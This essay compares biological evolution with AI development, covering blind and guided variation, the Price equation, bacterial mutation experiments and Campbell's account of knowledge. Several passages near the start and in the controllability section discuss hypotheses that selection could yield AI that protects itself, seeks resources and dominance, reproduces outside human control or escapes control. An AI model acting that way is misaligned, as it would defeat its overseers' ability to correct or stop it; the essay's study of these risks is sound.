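# Evolutionary analogies for AI development: blind variation, guided search and controllability

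## What do "blind", "guided" and "controllable" mean?

In both biological evolution and the development of artificial intelligence (AI), a process produces variants and some standard determines which of them last. In evolution, the variants are organisms with slightly different genomes, and those that leave more offspring become more common. In AI development, the variants may be neural networks with different weights (the numbers that control how a network turns input into output), several answers from one network, or rewritten versions of a program. The standard is a score or a person's choice.

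The comparison between evolution and the development of machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* cites the English novelist Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Today people on both sides of the argument about AI risk rely on the comparison. Some optimists think AI systems will lack a human-like hunger for power because, unlike humans, they are not products of natural selection. But Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems, because they vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into their successors. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he reasoned, the likely result is AI that protects itself, gathers resources and seeks dominance.

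The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument switches between two meanings of "natural selection", a broad one that includes dog breeding and a narrow one that covers only selection nobody directs. They argue that Hendrycks shows AI development fits the broad meaning, then draws a conclusion that requires the narrow one. They do accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision and competed with one another. They also set aside instrumental convergence, a worry that does not depend on the evolutionary argument. This is the idea that staying in existence and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable AI might seek both even if it had no evolutionary history.

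### What natural selection requires

The usual starting point is a short list by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, put it, a population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
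- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents in what affects reproduction.

In 1970 Lewontin stated the heredity condition as a correlation between the fitness of parents and the fitness of their offspring. His later version requires only that the trait be heritable, and Godfrey-Smith (2007) prefers it in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose tall people have more offspring in one generation, height runs in families, and height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. Average height still rises, even though fitness was not heritable.

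These conditions are general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be inherited through culture as well as genes. He also did not require scarcity. If one of two strains of bacteria divides faster, they are under selection even when they have more broth than they can use. His most striking example involves RNA molecules rather than organisms. Sol Spiegelman's group mixed RNA, the raw materials for RNA and a copying enzyme in a test tube, and occasional copying mistakes produced new variants. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took one minute.

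Godfrey-Smith points out that the conditions do not require variation to be random and do not distinguish natural from artificial selection. A kennel that breeds for obedience meets them as fully as a wolf pack does. Showing that AI development meets them therefore establishes very little about what kind of AI will result. That depends on how the variants arise and who or what chooses among them.

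### Blind variation and the loaded die

Biologists call variation "blind" or "random" when the chance that a variant arises does not depend on whether it would be useful. In everyday English, these words suggest that every outcome is equally likely or that nothing causes it, but the biological sense implies neither. Sober (2024), in *Mutation*, attributes to Darwin the view that mutations have causes but do not arise because they would be good for the organism.

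A loaded die shows how variation can be biased and still blind. Suppose each face stands for a variant, and only a four is useful in the present environment. The die is weighted so that six comes up half the time and every other face a tenth of the time. The outcomes are far from uniform and have an ordinary physical cause, but the die is blind because its weighting doesn't depend on which face is useful. If the environment changes so that six becomes the useful face, the same die yields a useful variant half the time instead of a tenth of the time. It is still blind, because its weighting matches the new environment only by luck.

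A die would be guided if its loading changed to favor whichever number was useful, giving more fours when four is useful and more twos when two is. To test whether a process is guided, we can keep the process the same, change which outcomes are useful, and see whether the odds shift to match. Good results in a single environment are not enough to show that a process is guided.

Some mutations are more likely than others, just as some faces of a loaded die are. Wagner (2012), in *The Role of Randomness in Darwinian Evolution*, notes that swaps of A with G or C with T in DNA are typically twice as frequent as all other swaps combined, even though there are more possible swaps of the other kind. This is because A and G are chemically similar, as are C and T. Wagner also reports that, on the evidence so far, mutations do not preferentially increase fitness, though some have challenged this claim.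 He explains that a haphazard change to a complex machine is more likely to break it than improve it. That is true, but it explains why improvements are rare, not whether mutation is blind. Mutation could be blind even if improvements were common.

Variation is guided when useful variants, as judged by some criterion, arise more often than they would if variation were blind. The criterion has to be stated each time. For example, a programmer who rewrites software to make it faster produces variants that are guided with respect to speed but may be blind with respect to security. Guidance is a matter of degree and does not require a mind. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, computes how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. These changes are guided with respect to that error, whatever other effects they have.

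### Four places where guidance can enter

A person can intervene at four points: variation, the selection criterion, inheritance and reproduction. They can have firm control over one of these and none over the others.

Aircraft design is an example of guided variation. Boudry and Friederich observe that designers relied partly on trial and error and partly on an understanding of aerodynamics, so even their untested designs were better than random ones. But they consider the selection criterion, which determines which variants are kept or copied, the more important place to intervene. Even if every variant arose at random, an intelligent selector could determine what the process selects for.

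Selectors, unlike designers, are limited by the variety already available to them. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about*, describe this difference in human culture, where people sometimes modify a practice themselves and sometimes pick the best of the practices around them. Picking changes only how common each practice is, so its effect depends on how much variety the population already contains. Modifying a practice doesn't require any variety. A designer could therefore improve one of ten identical candidates, even though a selector would have nothing to choose between.

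Inheritance concerns what is passed on, how faithfully, and from whom. Animals get nearly all their genes from two parents. AI developers may copy a model's weights exactly, train new weights and carry over only the data and methods, or borrow an idea from a competitor. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing mixes lines of descent and makes AI development less like standard cases of Darwinian evolution.

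Finally, someone may decide whether a copy is made at all. Control of reproduction is the most common test of whether an animal population is domesticated. By that test the house cat is at best half domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the same test to separate two futures for AI systems that can evolve. In a breeder scenario, people impose the selection criterion and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce outside human control and selection arises from the environment. Boudry disagrees with them about how near the danger is but accepts the distinction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

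In the breeder scenario, people control both the copying and the criterion for selection, but they could control one without the other. A company might decide when to make every copy of its models and still let market demand determine which line it continues, so that nobody has deliberately chosen the criterion. Evolution also need not be blind if humans lose control of it. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI systems capable of planning could guide their own evolution.

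Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a mixed case in which AI programs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. So people set the fitness function but have no say over which designs the programs propose. Separating these kinds of control is also useful in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list controlling replication, controlling heredity and reshaping selection as different things a regulator might do, and want measurable thresholds for when to do them.

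### The Price equation

There is a compact way to keep selection apart from changes that happen in the passage from parent to offspring. George Price, an American chemist and journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived it around 1970. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives, with simpler notation, it reads:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

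Here $z$ is the value of some trait in a parent, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The parent's relative fitness, $w$, is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so $w$ averages 1. $\Delta z$ is the gap between a parent's trait value and the average of its offspring. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The remaining term, the transmission term, is the average of $\Delta z$ across parents, with more weight given to parents with more offspring.

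Take a population in which half the members have a trait value of 1 and leave one offspring each, and half have a value of 3 and leave three. The mean trait is 2. Mean fitness is also 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. A covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{0.5 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 3}{2} - 1 \times 2 = 0.5$$

If offspring match their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and the mean rises from 2 to 2.5. Counting the offspring directly gives the same mean, because for every two parents, one with value 1 and one with value 3, there is one offspring with value 1 and three with value 3. Trait and fitness have the same values in this example, so it also illustrates a result of the statistician R. A. Fisher that Harris derives from Price's equation. With perfect copying, mean fitness rises by its variance divided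 by its mean, here 1 divided by 2. Harris adds that this increase is no longer guaranteed once offspring can differ appreciably from their parents.

If the offspring of both kinds of parent instead average 0.2 below their parents, as they might if most changes do damage, the transmission term is −0.2 and the new mean is 2.3. If guidance puts the offspring an average of 0.2 above their parents, the new mean is 2.7. The selection term is the same in all three cases.

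A positive transmission term does not by itself show that variation is guided. A die loaded towards high numbers would also give offspring that average 0.2 above their parents, and would continue to do so even if low numbers became the useful ones. The equation is also an identity, so it holds for any population once its terms have been measured. As Gardner stresses, it does not predict what will happen next.

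Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers of the previous generation. In one version, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose teachers at random but simplified the songs a little as they forgot details. In a third, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners' simplifications more than cancelled the effect. Songs became simpler at nearly the same rate in all three versions. So we can't infer from a steady trend what selection favoured, and someone who controls the selection criterion but not transmission may see the population move in the wrong direction. Nettle thinks this is seldom a problem for genes, because the average change during transmission is usually close to zero.

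Reading the two terms as separate causes is risky because fitness appears in both, as Okasha and Otsuka observe in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. In the running example, if only the offspring of parents with value 3 improve, each by 0.4, the transmission term is 0.3 and the mean rises by 0.8 in total. Without selection it would have risen by 0.2, so selection made a difference of 0.6. Without the improvement it would have risen by 0.5, so the improvement made a difference of 0.3. These differences add up to 0.9 rather than 0.8 because 0.1 of the gain needed both selection and the improvement, and is counted twice. The contributions of guided variation and selection separate cleanly only when fitness is uncorrelated with the size of the change from parent to offspring.

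### How a language model gets its weights

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining usually begins with random weights. The network receives passages from an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, and predicts each next token. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the computer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The finished weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact and style that no developer wrote in by hand. This procedure changes a single set of weights step by step, without a population of competing networks. The developers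 choose the text, the layout of the network and the measure of error.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards, and it looks more like selection. The model makes several attempts at a task, which differ because the computer draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A grader then scores them. The grader may be a program that checks the answer, a person, or another model trained to predict people's ratings. Suppose two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25. One common scheme subtracts this average from each reward, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. A gradient step then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. Only attempts that the model produces can earn a reward. If the grader mistakenly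 rewards a bad attempt, the target is misspecified, meaning that the selection criterion differs from what the developers want.

Developers also carry out a slower kind of selection around both procedures when they compare finished models, release some and drop others. People made these decisions in developing GPT-5. Boudry and Friederich remark that GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. AI systems now have a substantial and growing part in designing their successors, as Harris notes, so people are no longer the only ones guiding variation. By his account, people still controlled the computing resources in April 2026.

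### What it means to control a system

People who say that an evolved or trained system is "out of control" may mean several things, one of which is that nobody can predict what it will be like. Steering requires only that a change in the process moves the result in the intended direction, so a process can be steerable without being predictable in detail. For example, a breeder who keeps the calmest puppies of each litter for breeding will probably get calmer dogs, without knowing what any given puppy will be like.

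"Controllability" here covers three abilities: steering what a system becomes, correcting or stopping it once it exists, and deciding whether it is copied. A developer can have some of these without the rest. The makers of a chess program that plays terribly may have steered its training badly, but they can still switch it off. A company that publishes a model's weights may understand the model well and be able to shut down every copy on its own machines, but it cannot decide how many copies others make.

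None of these terms means "safe". Boudry and Friederich give the example of an army that selects AI systems for lethality. If the army decides which systems get built and copied, the systems are domesticated in the technical sense but still very dangerous.

Choosing which AI systems to breed may also make them harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong, partly because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures, and partly because usefulness trades off against controllability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains the trade-off through a comparison with livestock. Farmers selected animals for traits, such as more wool, that didn't affect people's ability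 to control their reproduction. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which might well help the systems escape control. The hypothesis that capability and resistance to control go together could turn out true of some capabilities and false of others.

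## Are mutations random with respect to what an organism needs?

In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, who was defending Darwin's theory in the *Atlantic Monthly*, suggested that variation "has been led along certain beneficial lines". Natural selection would still sort the variants, but something would have steered which variants arose. Darwin replied in *To Asa Gray*, a letter of 26 November that year, that he could not believe this. His example was the fantail, a fancy pigeon with an abnormal spread of tail feathers. On Gray's view, Darwin wrote, the feathers must have varied "in order to gratify the caprice of a few men". Yet he thought that if a wild bird had used such a tail to sail before the wind, everyone would have admired the design.

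Darwin later made the same point by comparing variations to uncut stones that have fallen from a cliff. An architect builds with them by choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. Each stone's shape has causes, such as the type of rock or the storm that brought it down, but those causes are unrelated to the builder's purpose. The shapes are accidental, or blind, in that sense. Darwin also allowed that climate and food might push many animals to vary in the same direction, though he thought the evidence for this was usually insufficient.

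The fantail pigeon is hard to explain if variation aims at benefit. But Darwin had no way to measure whether a variant arose more often when it was useful than when it wasn't. That requires millions of organisms and a way to find the rare mutants among them.

### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die. It often turns cloudy again later because a few resistant bacteria have multiplied. In the early twentieth century, some bacteriologists thought the virus induced this resistance, while others thought it killed everything except mutants that were already resistant. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found that counting the survivors could distinguish the two explanations. Testing the survivors can't do this, because their offspring are resistant under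 either explanation.

Suppose exposure causes the resistance. Each bacterium then has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever its ancestry. If we grew many cultures in parallel and exposed them all, the numbers of survivors would differ only by chance. The counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With a mean of 30, most cultures would have between 20 and 40 survivors.

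If resistance instead arises by mutation while the culture is growing, before there is any virus, the number of resistant cells depends heavily on when the mutation happens. A mutation in the last round of division leaves one or two resistant cells, while one ten rounds earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rare because there are few cells to mutate, so most cultures should have few resistant cells and an occasional one should have a huge number. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, where a short run of play usually loses money but occasionally hits the jackpot.

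The mathematics is short. Let $N$ be the final number of bacteria and $a$ the mutation rate, and choose the unit of time so that the population grows by a factor of $e$ in each unit. At a time $\tau$ before the virus arrives there are $Ne^{-\tau}$ bacteria, so a brief interval $d\tau$ produces $aNe^{-\tau}d\tau$ mutations on average, and each leaves $e^{\tau}$ descendants. The two exponentials cancel in the mean, which means that every generation contributes equally to the expected count. In the variance they don't cancel, because the number of descendants enters squared. Adding up over a total growing time $t$ gives

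$$\text{mean} = aNt, \qquad \text{variance} = aN(e^{t}-1)$$

After twenty doublings the variance is about 76,000 times the mean, whereas the two would be equal if exposure caused resistance. Most of this variance comes from very early mutations, which a limited set of cultures will probably not contain. Luria and Delbrück therefore also calculated the smaller variance they would expect in practice.

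They started each culture of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* with only 50 to 500 cells, so that it was unlikely to contain any resistant bacteria at first. In one experiment they grew 87 cultures to about 240 million bacteria each and spread each entire culture on a plate covered with virus. Twenty-nine cultures had no resistant bacteria, 17 had one, and four had more than 200. The mean number per culture was 28.6 and the variance was 6,431, about 225 times the mean. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had no resistant bacteria. To check that the plating wasn't erratic, they also plated ten samples from a single culture, which had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15.

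The results fit the mutation hypothesis well, but not perfectly. Across the 87 cultures, the standard deviation was 2.8 times the mean, compared with 1.5 under their theory and 0.19 under a Poisson distribution. They attributed the excess to more early mutations than their simple model allowed for. *Microfluidic Ecology Unravels the Genetic and Ecological Drivers of T4r Bacteriophage Resistance* summarises a later reanalysis by Holmes and colleagues. A model in which exposure causes all the resistance fails, but a model that combines spontaneous and exposure-induced resistance fits as well as one in which all of it is spontaneous. The experiment therefore rules out exposure as the sole cause, but exposure may have made a minor contribution.

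Resistant mutants appeared even though the bacteria were growing where resistance was useless. This is strong evidence that a mutation need not be useful to arise, but weaker evidence that usefulness never raises the odds, because the virus killed sensitive cells so quickly that they had hardly any time to respond. Luria and Delbrück confined their conclusion to their own case. *What is mutation?*, a review of mutation in microbes, recounts how the microbiologists Esther and Joshua Lederberg later found much the same for resistance to many antibiotics.

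### Starving bacteria

Starvation acts on bacteria more slowly than a virus does, and Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988) took advantage of this in *The origin of mutants*. They concluded that cells may have some way of choosing which mutations occur. Cairns used *E. coli* with a defect in a gene for digesting the sugar lactose and gave them only lactose to eat. The cells could not grow, yet mutants able to digest lactose kept appearing. According to Discover's *Survival of the Mutable*, there were as many as one would expect if the cells had divided 100 times.

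The starving cells produced many mutations that did them no good, as well as the ones they needed. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) points this out in rejecting directed mutation, the idea that cells produce a mutation because they need it. If that happened, variation would be guided in just the way Darwin had denied. Biologists have disagreed for decades about how to explain the surplus of useful mutants.

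One camp holds that starvation and other stresses switch on cellular responses that raise the mutation rate. The other points out that the defective gene in the most-studied strain still works a little, so a cell that happens to have extra copies of it can grow slowly on lactose. *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms* (Hastings, Slack and colleagues, 2004) describes two kinds of cell that regained the ability to grow on lactose, one with a small change that repairs the gene and another with more than 20 times the usual number of copies. The second camp holds that the copies come first. By the time a small colony has 100,000 cells with, say, 20 copies each, it contains two million copies of the gene, and mutation at the ordinary rate is likely to repair one of them.

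*The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* reports two findings that are hard to reconcile with this view. Colonies of only two cells already consisted entirely of repaired mutants, with no stage of extra copies, and disabling one DNA-copying enzyme eliminated the extra copies without reducing the number of repairs. These findings favour the stress explanation in this strain. In one of the other proposals, damage to a gene leads the cell to make a working protein before the DNA itself has changed. The protein lets the cell grow, and copying the damaged DNA then makes the change permanent. The damage can fall anywhere, and starvation filters which damage becomes heritable. *Evidence for Retromutagenesis as a Mechanism for Adaptive Mutation in Escherichia coli* describes an experimental test of this idea.

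*Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* notes that in both of the main explanations, mutations occur independently of their effect on fitness, so the quarrel matters less to the question of blindness than it might seem. Suppose that in well-fed cells, a mutation for digesting lactose and a mutation for digesting some other sugar each arise once in a billion cells. Under directed mutation, starving the cells on lactose would raise the rate of the lactose mutation to ten in a billion and leave the other unchanged, whereas stress-induced mutation would raise both rates to ten in a billion.

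Stress therefore affects when cells mutate but not which mutations they get. A starving cell has more to gain from change than a well-fed one, so mutating more under stress may well help it, but useless and harmful mutations increase along with the useful ones. It is also unclear how far the timing is an adaptation, since some of the extra mutations might be an unavoidable by-product of repairing damaged DNA. *What is mutation?* suggests more broadly that regulated mutation may be the rule from bacteria to humans. That would seriously undermine the idea of a constant mutation rate, but not the idea that mutations occur regardless of which ones the organism needs.

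### Biased, acquired and borrowed variation

Mutation is also uneven across the genome, and this can determine which adaptations appear. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes an experiment in which Couce and colleagues exposed 192 lines of *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines came from a normal parent and others from one of two mutant parents, each prone to a different type of DNA change. These differences in bias changed the course of adaptation. But each parent's bias existed before exposure to the antibiotic, so the mutations were still random with respect to what the bacteria needed.

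Thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, is a harder case. Monroe and colleagues reported in 2022 that new mutations were about half as frequent inside the plant's genes as in the DNA around them, and rarer still in essential genes. Critics replied that many of the apparent mutations were errors in reading or aligning the DNA, which could produce the same pattern. If the finding holds, mutation is guided in the limited sense that the bias spares the plant some harmful changes. But the bias would not follow the plant's present needs. If a new climate made a change in an essential gene useful, the bias would still make that change rarer.

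CRISPR, by contrast, lets a bacterium copy a short stretch of an invading virus's DNA into its own genome. The bacterium makes RNA from the stretch, which guides an enzyme to cut matching DNA and destroy the virus when it next invades. The bacterium's descendants inherit the stretch and the protection. *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* links this to Lamarck, the French naturalist whose name now stands for the inheritance of acquired traits. If a different virus attacks, the bacterium stores a different sequence. The variation shifts to match what is useful, so it is neither uniform nor blind.

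This guidance is narrow, since copying an invader's DNA doesn't help against heat or starvation. But it shows that the blindness of mutation is an empirical finding with exceptions. Luria and Delbrück were perhaps lucky in their choice of strain. *Historical Highlight* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) suggests that a different strain of *E. coli* might have given results that were harder to interpret, given what biologists now know about bacterial defences. If a population got all its resistance from CRISPR after exposure, the counts of resistant bacteria should cluster around their mean, much as the hypothesis that Luria and Delbrück rejected in 1943 predicted.

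Bacteria also acquire whole genes from one another through horizontal gene transfer. *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli* identifies this, alongside mutation, as a key source of traits such as antibiotic resistance. An acquired gene has usually worked in another cell, so it is much more likely to be useful than a random string of DNA.

Whether gene transfer between bacteria is blind depends on whether we look at the individual cells or at the pool of genes they draw from. Imagine that one bacterium in a hundred carries a resistance gene, and that a course of antibiotics raises this to ninety in a hundred by killing most of the rest. A newcomer that takes up a gene from this community is now far more likely to get the resistance gene, just when it needs it. Neither the donor nor the newcomer has detected the need, but selection has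 changed the pool of available genes. This fits the psychologist Donald Campbell's claim that guidance comes from earlier selection. The pool gives no such advantage against a drug that none of the neighbouring bacteria has ever encountered.

### How evolution shapes its own variation

Earlier selection can also shape how new mutations affect bodies within a single lineage. Mutations change DNA, but selection acts on the bodies that develop from it. When a mutation lengthens a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it, so the animal doesn't need a separate mutation for each. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call their account of this process "facilitated variation". Mutations may be entirely blind and still produce workable bodies far more often than randomly rearranging the parts would.

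Development is a product of evolution, so evolution can alter the variation on which it later acts. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) note in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that, on the conventional view, evolution can't shape that variation to suit environments the lineage has never met, because selection can't favour a trait for a benefit that hasn't arrived. They look for a way round this in models of learning. A network that learns by small adjustments to its connections can respond well to new examples if they share a structure with the ones it has seen. Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, a co-author of *Evolvable AI*, have argued that selection on the connections between genes can do something similar.

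Suppose an animal's left and right legs can each be any of ten lengths. If separate genes set the two lengths, a mutation that redraws both at random has a one in a hundred chance of producing any particular combination. Now suppose every past environment has favoured legs of equal length, though not always the same length, and a single gene has come to control both. A random mutation to that gene has a one in ten chance of producing any particular matched pair, even at a length no ancestor had, and no chance of producing an unmatched pair. The lineage has generalised from its past, which will leave it worse off if it ever has to live on a permanent slope, where unequal legs would help.

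Simulated populations behave this way when the same goals recur, but evidence from living things was scarce for a long time. Wagner (2022) wrote that biologists still had little experimental evidence that selection produces evolvability. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) provided some.

The researchers used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can switch by mutation between a form that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, and a form that makes none. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. After each lineage had grown in its tube for a few days, the researchers looked for colonies of the opposite form to the starting one and used a single such colony to begin the next round. A lineage that failed to produce one went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. Selection within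 each tube therefore favoured cells that grew well in that round, while selection between tubes favoured lineages that could produce the opposite form in time for the next.

The experiment had four populations of eight lineages. Two populations evolved a crude solution, losing a DNA-repair gene and raising their mutation rate at least 300-fold across the whole genome. Another died out at the 48th switch. The fourth population survived 80 switches with its overall mutation rate unchanged. Its mutations were spread over 84 genes but came to concentrate in one that regulates cellulose production.

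Near the start of that gene, a sequence of seven DNA letters had begun to repeat. When a cell copies repeated DNA, it sometimes slips, adding or dropping a repeat. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so one extra repeat of seven garbles the gene and turns cellulose production on. Dropping the repeat, or adding two more to make 21 extra letters, restores the gene and turns production off. The more repeats there are, the more often the cell slips. With five extra repeats, mutations of this type were more than 10,000 times as frequent in the gene as in the ancestor. After the repeats appeared, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

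Several mutations that increased the gene's activity spread because they immediately produced the form the cells needed, and heavier use of the gene happened to make slips more likely. These mutations therefore avoid a standard objection to evolved evolvability, which is that a mutation that only helps later will be lost before it does. Barnett and colleagues then ran 32 new lineages with a thirtieth of the population size and only 24 hours per switch. Most made the first switch by dropping their one extra repeat, and all of those died at the next switch. The lineages that instead gained two more repeats, making three extra in all, came to dominate, and after ten switches the survivors had an average of eight extra repeats.

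### Does this count as foresight?

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. The paper itself more cautiously describes natural selection as a blind process whose products can appear to have foresight. Paul Rainey, a co-author, says in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025) that such mechanisms can emerge "without violating the principles of evolution".

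The careful version is right, because nothing in the cell detects which form will be useful next. If the researchers had stopped alternating and rewarded only one form from then on, the repeats would have kept slipping, and the lineage would have kept producing the wrong form at a very high rate until selection removed the repeats. The mutations suit the environment because it kept alternating and past selection loaded the die accordingly. A loaded die can also match a new environment by luck, but this match has a cause and will last as long as the alternation does.

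One could call that foresight in a modest sense, since it relies on past conditions recurring. The follow-up experiment changed how often the bacteria had to switch but kept the same two forms, so it didn't test how the lineage would cope with an unfamiliar demand. Changing the repeats did have an indirect benefit, however. When the bacteria switched away from cellulose, 21% of the switches made this way came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of the others, and at least some of the additional mutations were useful. Barnett and colleagues think that cells that solve the familiar problem early have more time to adapt to everything else.

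How common this is in nature remains uncertain. Only one of the four populations evolved the local switch, and the researchers call their regime contrived because they strictly enforced the death and replacement of lineages. They expect something similar in disease-causing bacteria, which must repeatedly evade a host's immune system and often have the same kind of mutation-prone repeats. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025) also find more than one route to evolvability, which is consistent with the different outcomes across the four populations.

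Some routes don't depend on a recurring environment. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then began selecting for a new colour. The proteins with a history of strong selection reached the new colour sooner, even though nothing in their past had favoured it. They folded more reliably, so they could tolerate more blind mutations.

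## Where does the guidance in a guided search come from?

Bacteria mutate without regard to what they need, but a mechanic whose engine won't start knows to check the battery and the fuel and ignore the exhaust. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that good guesses like hers ultimately come from the same process that adapts bacteria, which he called blind variation and selective retention.

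Campbell compared a modern physicist with the physicist's distant, virus-like ancestor. An enormous amount of knowledge separates them, and nobody gave the lineage any of it. Applying existing knowledge doesn't add to it, so each real gain must have come from an attempt whose success nobody could foresee, one as blind as the attempts that failed.

This seems to clash with the fact that people, and many animals, do much better than chance. Campbell answered that the shortcuts we use to avoid trial and error contain knowledge gained through earlier trial and error. He added that every shortcut still involves blind trials at some level, though these take less effort. He called these claims his "Basic Selectionist Dogma", and they reappear in Campbell (1997), *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*, published posthumously.

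In *Without Miracles*, Cziko (1995) explains the shortcuts using the example of a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. With only his hands, he has to feel along the walls and may fall down the stairs. With a cane, he can probe ahead and find the furniture before he walks into it. A device that turns distance into sound would let him search a whole room while standing still. None of these tools tells him in advance where the door is, but each reduces the risk or effort of a wrong guess.

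Campbell arranged such substitutes in a hierarchy of eleven levels, with genetic adaptation at the bottom and science at the top. The bacterium *E. coli* is near the bottom. It keeps swimming while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles until it faces a random new direction. A person who imagines several places for a piano before moving it is further up. The levels are nested because the tests used at one level are products of selection at another. For example, we learn to avoid things that cause pain, and natural selection shaped which things cause it.

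Selection produces knowledge only of whatever did the selecting. Campbell came to think this was a serious problem for evolutionary accounts of science. He noticed that variation, selection and reproduction described the Appalachian churches of his grandfather, uncle and cousins just as well as research groups. A belief can survive because it holds a group together, and it will then guide whoever inherits it towards group loyalty, not necessarily towards the truth.

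### Is a good guess still blind?

The chemist August Kekulé worked out in the nineteenth century that the benzene molecule forms a ring. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, uses his case to argue that scientific guesses are not blind in the biologist's sense. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him think of the ring and then judge it. Kronfeldner calls this overlap "coupling", and blind mutation lacks it.

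One reply is that evolution is also partly constrained. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where guesses come from*, accept that rules of thumb direct our guesses, but compare these rules to preadaptations, the existing structures from which evolution builds complex organs. They argue that many of the rules originally came from blind variation and selection. Kronfeldner objects that this explains why the knowledge is there but not what it does now. A giraffe's past evolution limits which giraffes can arise next, but it didn't create the trees that determine which giraffes eat well. A scientist's existing beliefs both limit the next idea and help determine whether it survives.

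Another reply, which goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, is that the unconscious mind shuffles ideas blindly and lets only the promising ones into consciousness. If so, a longer break from a problem should produce more insights, because it allows more time for shuffling. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Seifert and colleagues in which the length of the break made no difference. Insights became more likely when people had first got stuck and then came across a chance clue. These results don't rule out unconscious shuffling, but they favour the explanation that a prepared mind recognises a useful accident.

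Campbell later suggested replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that we don't know in advance whether an idea will work. Kekulé's idea was both guided and unjustified in this sense. Kronfeldner thinks that this change saves the theory by making it nearly trivial, since few people would deny that ideas can fail. This seems right as a criticism of Campbell's account of how people think. But it doesn't undermine his claim about where guidance comes from, because the chemistry that guided Kekulé came from earlier guesses that he and other chemists had tested.

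The psychologist Dean Simonton tried to settle the matter by measuring how "sighted" an idea is. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $p$, is the initial probability that the person will produce the idea. The second, $u$, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, $v$, is how far the person knew this beforehand. Its sightedness is

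$$s = p\,u\,v$$

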